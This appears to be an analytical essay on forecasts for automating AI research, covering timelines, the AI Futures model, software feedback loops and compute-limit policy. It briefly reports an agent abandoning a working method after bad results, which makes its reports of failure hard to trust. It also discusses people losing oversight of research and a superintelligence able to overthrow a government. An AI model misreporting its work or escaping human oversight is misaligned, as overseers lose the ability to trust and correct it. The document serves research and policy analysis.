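The predicted order has held up fairly well. The main surprise is how good models became at making code run faster. The researchers had been unsure about this task, although its results are easy to check.

Most of the researchers were too cautious about the pace. Owen showed them two sample tests for AI: swapping part of a language model for a version that needs less compute and measuring the effect, and fixing a timing bug in code for AI chips. Six of the eight thought that AI able to pass such tests would automate much of their work, but six also doubted that such AI would come soon. Two years later, OpenAI's "research intern" could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, which is close to what the two optimists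 had expected by 2029.

The researchers named five obstacles: reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long texts, deep reasoning, and novelty. Long texts have become much less of a problem, but reliability is still an obstacle. One researcher told Owen that when an agent reports that a new design failed, it is hard to tell whether the design was bad or the agent made a mistake. In Epoch AI's test of invention, Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO after several bad results, although the method had worked for its inventors.

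### Dates for different events

Most current forecasts also put engineering first, but their dates refer to different events. OpenAI uses "automated researcher" to mean a system that advances AI research under human supervision. Clark is forecasting something stronger, a leading model that can train its own successor with no human involvement. OpenAI could therefore meet its goal in March 2028 while the event Clark forecasts is still years away. Clark expects less advanced models to demonstrate this first, because leading models cost far more and depend on the work of many people.

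In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. AI would then speed up its own development enough to match the best experts in every field by 2030. This is a sharp change from *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, where Patel (2025) called continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, a huge bottleneck. Patel still thinks that models' poor learning abilities hold them back in ordinary office jobs, but no longer expects this to delay them for long in AI research.

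Two other dates come from mathematical models. One is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo. The other is METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

| Forecaster | Falls first | Lasts longer | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Well-defined tasks of a few days | Setting priorities, judging results, compute | An automated researcher that works under supervision | March 2028 (a goal) |
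| Clark | Engineering | Original ideas | A leading model can train its successor alone | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, with Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings | Coding | Research judgment | Superintelligence, AI much better than the best people at virtually all mental tasks | Median mid-2030 |
| METR | Coding and judgment not separated | Coding and judgment not separated | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
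| Patel | Well-defined problems, then AI research | Jobs that depend on continual learning | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | AI research | Learning from little data | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Erdil | Video games and simple robot tasks | Compute and real-world data | An intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
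| Erdil | As above | As above | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The last three rows come from Patel's November debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. "Full automation" in Erdil's 2040 forecast probably means all human work, since his nearer predictions include robots folding laundry. The twelve years between his date and OpenAI's goal therefore don't measure how much he and OpenAI disagree about AI research. A better comparison is the probability each guest gave for an intelligence explosion before 2029, which was about 20% for Erdil and above 50% for Kokotajlo. They agreed that this was not a huge difference.

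Kokotajlo's figures are also hard to compare. With Kokotajlo's August settings, the AI Futures model put the median date for superintelligence in mid-2030, but by November Kokotajlo expected it in 2027. Kokotajlo may have changed their mind, or may have been giving the most likely year rather than the median. The median is later than the most likely year when a long delay is possible.

Some forecasts also apply only if nobody intervenes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of a forecast by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano: a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development. A law or a company's pause could prevent this even if Christiano had judged the technology correctly.

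### Research judgment in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over more and more coding until it can do all of it, which is the Automated Coder milestone. In the second, AI gets better at research judgment until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third, these AI researchers develop superintelligence.

The second stage matters because an Automated Coder still needs chips and time for its experiments. Once AI does all the coding, faster coding adds little, but better judgment makes each experiment more valuable. In the model, a researcher three standard deviations above the human median has ideas worth 3.7 times as much as the median researcher's, and each further three standard deviations multiplies the value by 3.7 again. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas worth about 50 times as much. Nobody knows whether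 the pattern continues that far, because no human researcher is anywhere near that level.

Better judgment leads to better algorithms, which make AI more capable and further improve its judgment. If judgment improves fast enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even if nothing else about the researchers improves. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

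Whether it happens depends on how much judgment improves as AI becomes more capable. Under Kokotajlo's settings, judgment doubles with roughly every 8-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the TasteVal multiplier had doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a gain of that size, judgment would improve fourfold at the first rate and elevenfold at the second.

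Jaffe and Sherburn put their rate into the AI Futures model and ran 10,000 simulations:

| Result | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date for superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |

They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the recent trend will continue and that research with thousands of chips follows the same trend as tasks on one chip. It also assumes that the parts of judgment TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve just as fast.

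The order in which barriers fall depends most on the assumption about choosing problems. Suppose that choosing experiments and choosing problems contribute equally to research judgment. If the choice of problems improved only as fast as TasteVal's multiplier did before December 2025, doubling every 15.7 points, judgment as a whole would double about every 7 points. That is close to the 8 points already in Kokotajlo's settings, so most of the change in the forecast would disappear. Jaffe and Sherburn's 95% interval for the recent rate, 3.1 to 8.8 points, also includes Kokotajlo's value.

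Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their trend to Cunningham and colleagues' test for self-sustaining progress. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, progress would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would sustain itself in the upper half of that range at best, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

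METR objects to a different part of the AI Futures model, its assumption about whether each doubling of the time horizon is harder or easier than the one before. Changing this assumption can move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. If every doubling takes four months, ten take 40 months, but if the first takes four months and each one after it takes 10% longer than the last, ten take 64 months. If each instead takes 10% less time than the last, any number of doublings fits within 40 months. METR thinks nobody can define time horizons precisely enough to settle this, and that rough estimates of labour uplift are a better guide. However, its own model doesn't separate coding from judgment, so it can't show which barrier falls first or how fast AI would improve afterwards.

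### How well past forecasts did

AI improved faster over the past 18 months than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with results and found that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

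| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

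The forecasts of fastest progress were among the most accurate. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes very rapid AI development, and Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it describes. The largest AI company's revenue grew faster than in the scenario.

This record is a good reason to distrust slow forecasts of AI capabilities, but because the misses share a cause, they are weaker evidence of a general bias than the same number of independent mistakes would be. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last, and that many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so anyone who had made the same compromise would have guessed too low on many benchmarks.

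Erdil's forecasts have also moved closer to the faster ones. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion with Kokotajlo and Cotra, Erdil's median forecast was that AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs in 40 years, compared with 4 years for Kokotajlo and 13 for Cotra. When launching Mechanize, Erdil told Patel that artificial general intelligence was about 30 years away. The 2040 median for full automation is only 14 years away, even though full automation is probably the most demanding of the three.

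It is less certain how far forecasters underestimated the speed of AI research itself. Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had risen 1.9-fold and guessed that AI caused 80% of the increase, a speedup of about 1.7 from AI. Greenblatt's forecast looks far too low by that measure, but METR's figure was only 1.4 when it included other companies' models, and 80% of that smaller increase gives a speedup of 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. If Tadepalli is right that extra experiment compute explains much of what METR credits to AI, the speedup from AI alone drops from 1.7 to 1.4 on the first estimate and from 1.3 to 1.2 on the second. Greenblatt was probably too cautious about Anthropic, but he may have been off by much less than the 1.9-fold estimate suggests.

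The AI Futures Project may also have underestimated how much AI would speed up research before coding is fully automated. Its December 2025 model put full automation three to five years later than its earlier models had, partly because it assumed a smaller speedup before then. METR found a near-doubling of research speed at Anthropic while people were still doing some of the coding.

### Why compute and problem choice may be different

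Forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores misjudged how fast models would improve. The limit that compute puts on research depends on other facts, such as how many chips a company has, how large its tests must be, and how well labour can replace compute. A forecaster could have been badly wrong about FrontierMath and still right that testing a new training method takes a week on a thousand chips.

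Recent OpenAI data show how hard it is to learn about this limit from faster research. In August 2026, the company's active experimenters ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. They were using agents more, but OpenAI's compute supply had also grown a lot, so the increase would look much the same whether agents had made compute less of a constraint or the company had bought more of it.

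Past mistakes in forecasting AI's abilities are partly relevant to forecasts about compute. If models choose experiments better than forecasters expect, each chip will also produce more useful results than expected. But better choices reduce the number of experiments needed without shortening the ones that remain.

Nobody has a comparable track record for problem choice, because it has had no good benchmark. The closest evidence is from mathematics. According to Todd, a December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, but AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027, partly from expecting a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

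So people have underestimated how soon AI would find new solutions as well as reproduce known ones. But mathematicians had already chosen the problem. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find deep new fields of mathematics.

Patel replies that this weakness matters less in AI research. AI companies mainly want methods that improve models, whether or not anyone knows why they work, while mathematicians want to understand their subject. AI could therefore be very useful by persistently trying ideas and combining them across fields, as it does in mathematics.

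This argument is strong for work such as speeding up code, where tests are quick and easy to run. It is weaker for pre-training. Checking a proof takes almost no effort compared with finding it, while testing a training recipe may cost millions of dollars. An AI that proposes a thousand recipes still needs a way to choose the few that deserve a large test. The success in mathematics shows that AI can find original solutions, but not that it can choose well among questions that are expensive to answer.

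### What would tell the forecasts apart

Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which automation could develop. The July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that people often talked past one another because they had different ones in mind:

- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of research and speeds it up by 20%, then tenfold, then a hundredfold. It soon removes any bottleneck that appears.
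- **Fizzle:** AI also does a growing share of research, but each improvement contributes too little to the next, and progress levels off.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI takes over some activities and not others, and the remaining ones limit the pace.
- **Expanding pie:** Researchers keep finding that progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people stay central.

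In all four scenarios, AI does more research now than it did a year ago, so some of the most striking figures can't be used to tell them apart. For example, Patel reports that Claude "led" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Growth that fast would fit an explosion, but it would also fit a fizzle whose limits had not yet appeared.

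Toner and colleagues suggest other things to measure. The camps should expect different results on at least these:

| Measurement | If rapid automation continues | If automation levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Time between AI mastering one level of research and the next | Short, even for the highest levels | A long stop before original ideas or strategy |
| New tasks for human researchers | AI soon takes them over too | People keep finding tasks that AI can't do |
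| Compute for experiments that AI designs | Most of the total | People still design the important experiments |
| Hiring | Companies need fewer research scientists as well as engineers | Companies hire scientists in place of junior engineers |
| Compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard | Falls faster and faster | Falls steadily or more slowly |

The first row refers to a ladder of research skills, which are, from bottom to top, engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy. When Toner and colleagues published their report in January 2026, they knew of no benchmark for the top two. TasteVal now tests part of coming up with ideas, and the best model has already outperformed the experts on it. This is evidence for rapid automation, although TasteVal supplies the problems and none of its solutions contained a new invention. There is still little evidence about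 strategy, and Toner and colleagues warn that more may not appear until shortly before full automation.

Keeping track of agents takes a growing amount of work at Anthropic, which gives some support to the expanding-pie view in the second row, but agents may take over that work as well.

Each camp can explain away results that go against it. At the workshop, models were still bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, but those expecting fast progress could blame the software that connected the model to the computer. Sceptics can likewise dismiss each newly automated task as one of the easy ones.

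Forecasters can reduce this problem by saying in advance what would count against their view, as Clark has done for the end of 2028. Kokotajlo's forecast can be checked sooner but is less decisive. Suppose Kokotajlo gives a 55% chance that AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, and a sceptic gives 10%. The odds shift towards Kokotajlo's view by a factor of 5.5 if it happens, but towards the sceptic's by only a factor of two if it doesn't.

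## What the order implies for automating AI research

Most forecasters expect engineering barriers to fall first, but disagree about whether judgment and compute barriers will follow. The remaining barriers will determine how fast automated research could go and what could slow it down. If judgment remains a barrier, people will direct many agents, and progress will depend on how well those people choose. If AI acquires judgment too, compute will limit the speed of research. If better software can make up for a shortage of compute, each advance may speed up the next.

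### People choose and agents do the work

Suppose a researcher needs an hour per experiment to choose it and judge its result, and agents do everything in between. In a working year of 2,000 hours, the researcher can direct 2,000 experiments. If one in twenty produces a useful result, that makes 100 a year. Doubling the number of agents would not raise that total, because the researcher has no more hours. Choosing experiments well enough that one in ten is useful would raise it to 200.

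Cunningham and colleagues describe the same bottleneck in terms of chips. If a company keeps adding compute to run agents while its research staff grows slowly, each extra chip contributes less.

The people who make these choices are also a safeguard, since they can refuse to continue. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that as people participate less in research, they could lose the opportunity and expertise to find and fix problems. A company could watch for this by recording how often its researchers overrule an agent's proposal, and sometimes running the rejected proposal anyway. Once the rejected experiments do as well as the ones researchers preferred, human judgment no longer adds much, at least to the technical choices.

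### Compute sets the pace

That point may come soon. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Research labour would then be plentiful. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. On one research benchmark, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper counts as a researcher's working day. That gives 20 million AI researchers, though the paper allows that the figure could be ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's models, and it leaves no compute for customers. But even 1% of that total would be 200,000 AI researchers, while leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

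Many researchers would therefore soon have more good experiments than they have the chips to run. Research could still speed up, because better AI earns money that buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop and think it is already operating inside individual companies. It is slower than a loop that runs through software alone.

### When progress feeds on itself

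Eth and Davidson ask whether a software feedback loop could keep progress accelerating without new chips, even as improvements get harder to find.

Progress accelerates if *r*, the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, is greater than 1. Cumulative effort means all the research done so far, so a field that has done 1,000 researcher-years of work needs another 1,000 to double the total.

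Suppose *r* is 2. Software then doubles each time cumulative effort grows by 41%, and each doubling takes 41% more work than the one before. But the same chips now run twice as many researchers, so the next doubling takes 1.41/2, or 71%, as long. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last while the workforce only doubles, so it takes twice as long. Starting from a first doubling of four months:

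| | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 2 | 4 months | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| *r* = 0.5 | 4 months | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

In the top row, any number of doublings takes less than 14 months in total. No real system could keep doubling without limit in that time, so the formula must stop applying before then. In the bottom row, the fifth doubling alone takes more than five years. When *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes four months.

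AI could do all AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off, but Cunningham and colleagues argue that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent it.

### What the estimates of *r* can bear

Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown, and concluded that *r* was probably above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are also above 1, between 1.2 and 1.9. But Chan, Winter and colleagues report 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes values below 1.

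The estimates could be wrong in either direction. They come from years when compute grew quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on larger training runs. If so, *r* would be lower on a fixed stock of chips. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pre-training, and including them could raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting people who published papers in each field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields.

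The largest uncertainty is how much progress depends on compute. If experiments matter as much as Ho and Whitfill's other figures imply, the returns to labour alone are well below 1, and progress with a fixed supply of chips follows the bottom row of the table.

Cotra points out that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Anthropic was also adding chips during that acceleration.

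### Ten times faster in 17 months

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues calculated how quickly progress could accelerate once AI did all the research. They assumed that returns stayed at their estimated level and that no other bottleneck emerged. If *A* is the quality of the software, it grows at a rate proportional to

*A*<sup>1 + *λ* − *β*</sup>

where *λ* measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio *λ*/*β* is *r*. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates gives 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, so each doubling takes 2<sup>−0.39</sup>, or 76%, as long as the last. The paper starts from a recent estimate that better software halves the compute needed to train a given model every 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.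 A year's worth of progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks.

Software progress reaches the tenfold pace only at the end of the period. The nine doublings take 17 months, compared with about 40 months at the old rate.

A *λ* of 1.40 looks too high, because it means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the usual assumption that *λ* is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. With *λ* at 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months. However, the calculation starts from today's pace, which leaves out any immediate speedup from millions of new AI researchers. Eth and Davidson expect progress to become much faster almost as soon as they arrive, which would shorten the wait.

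Whether returns hold up matters more. Chan, Winter and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches its physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those limits are. If *r* fell to 1 after five doublings, for example, the pace would level off at about four times today's.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson guesses that an explosion would have a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

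### If every generation takes three months to train

A better training method adds nothing to the AI workforce until someone trains a model with it. Ord calls the time it takes to develop a method and train a model with it the "generation time", and shows that capability can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

If new AI researchers can start work only every three months in the earlier sequence with *r* at 2, the software is nine times as good after a year, instead of the 68 times it would reach without the delay. After 18 months, it is 111 times as good. The first generation improves the software by 49%, and the sixth improves it more than fourfold.

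Growth of this kind is still faster than exponential, but its curve never becomes vertical. Ord considers this an important possibility that most models of an intelligence explosion overlook. A fixed retraining time therefore delays an explosion but doesn't necessarily prevent one. The example optimistically assumes that researchers make full progress while they wait for the next model. If they also had to wait three months for experimental results, each generation would gain less.

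### Anthropic's three futures

*When AI builds itself*, from the Anthropic Institute, sorts the possibilities differently. In its first scenario, which the institute considers unlikely, the trend stalls for lack of judgment, chips or energy. The institute expects large changes even then. Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks of use, and fixing them became harder than finding them.

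In the second future, people choose the direction and agents do the work. The institute suggests that 100 people could then do the work of 10,000, or even 100,000. By Amdahl's law, people's share of the work would have to shrink to 1% for the lower figure and 0.1% for the higher one. The institute estimates that setting direction takes a single-digit percentage of the work, so 1% is at the bottom of its range and 0.1% is below it.

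In the third future, AI builds its own successors, and the pace depends on how much compute is available "or the speed of discovering various efficiencies". If compute is the constraint, the supply of chips limits how fast progress can go. But if efficiencies can substitute for more compute and *r* is above 1, progress accelerates on the chips a company already has.

Even then, much of life might change slowly. As the institute points out, even a more intelligent AI can't learn in a weekend what a drug does over decades of use. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might rapidly get better at improving algorithms, where it can check its results, without improving as fast at most other valuable work. Benchmarks of AI research would then overstate AI's effect on people outside the field.

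### What limits on research compute would do

In the 100-hour project, experiments took 30 hours. Suppose a law halves the chips available for research, and this doubles the wait:

| | Time before the limit | Time after | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 h | 130 h | 23% |
| Coding 10x faster | 55 h | 85 h | 35% |
| Coding and judgment take no time | 30 h | 60 h | 50% |

The same limit on compute has more than twice the effect once compute is the only barrier left. While judgment remains scarce, a government could slow research about as well by requiring people to understand each step. After AI takes over the decisions that require judgment, compute is the main thing a government can still restrict without putting people back into the process.

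A fixed limit is weaker if progress speeds up further progress. Halving the number of chips halves the number of AI researchers they can run, so every doubling in the *r* = 2 sequence takes twice as long: 8 months, then 5.7, 4, 2.8 and 2. This delays progress, but each doubling is still shorter than the last by the same proportion as without the limit. To hold the pace steady, a regulator would have to keep lowering the limit.

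Governments therefore need to know which barrier is holding research back. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report the research data that Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish. They also want to know how companies decide to give AI more responsibility inside the laboratory, because current reporting rules mostly don't cover AI's use there or don't specify what to measure. Ord's analysis suggests adding the generation time to these reports. If it keeps shrinking while the gain from each generation doesn't, AI progress is starting to speed up further progress.

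Such reports would have to arrive quickly. At ten times today's pace, a quarterly report would cover what now takes two and a half years. For this reason, Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses in advance, including ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers to slow every company except a favoured one.

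Ord also mentions a cap on how much capability may increase each month. The cap would apply whatever was driving progress, but it would require a reliable measure of capability, and even METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely with the method. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure capability, although the same chips can be switched between running experiments and serving customers from day to day.

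Limits in one country would also put its companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But it considers training runs far easier to hide than missile silos, and ways to verify compliance with past arms-control agreements took decades to develop. If progress could become ten times faster within two years of full automation, work on verification would have to be well advanced before AI took over the research.
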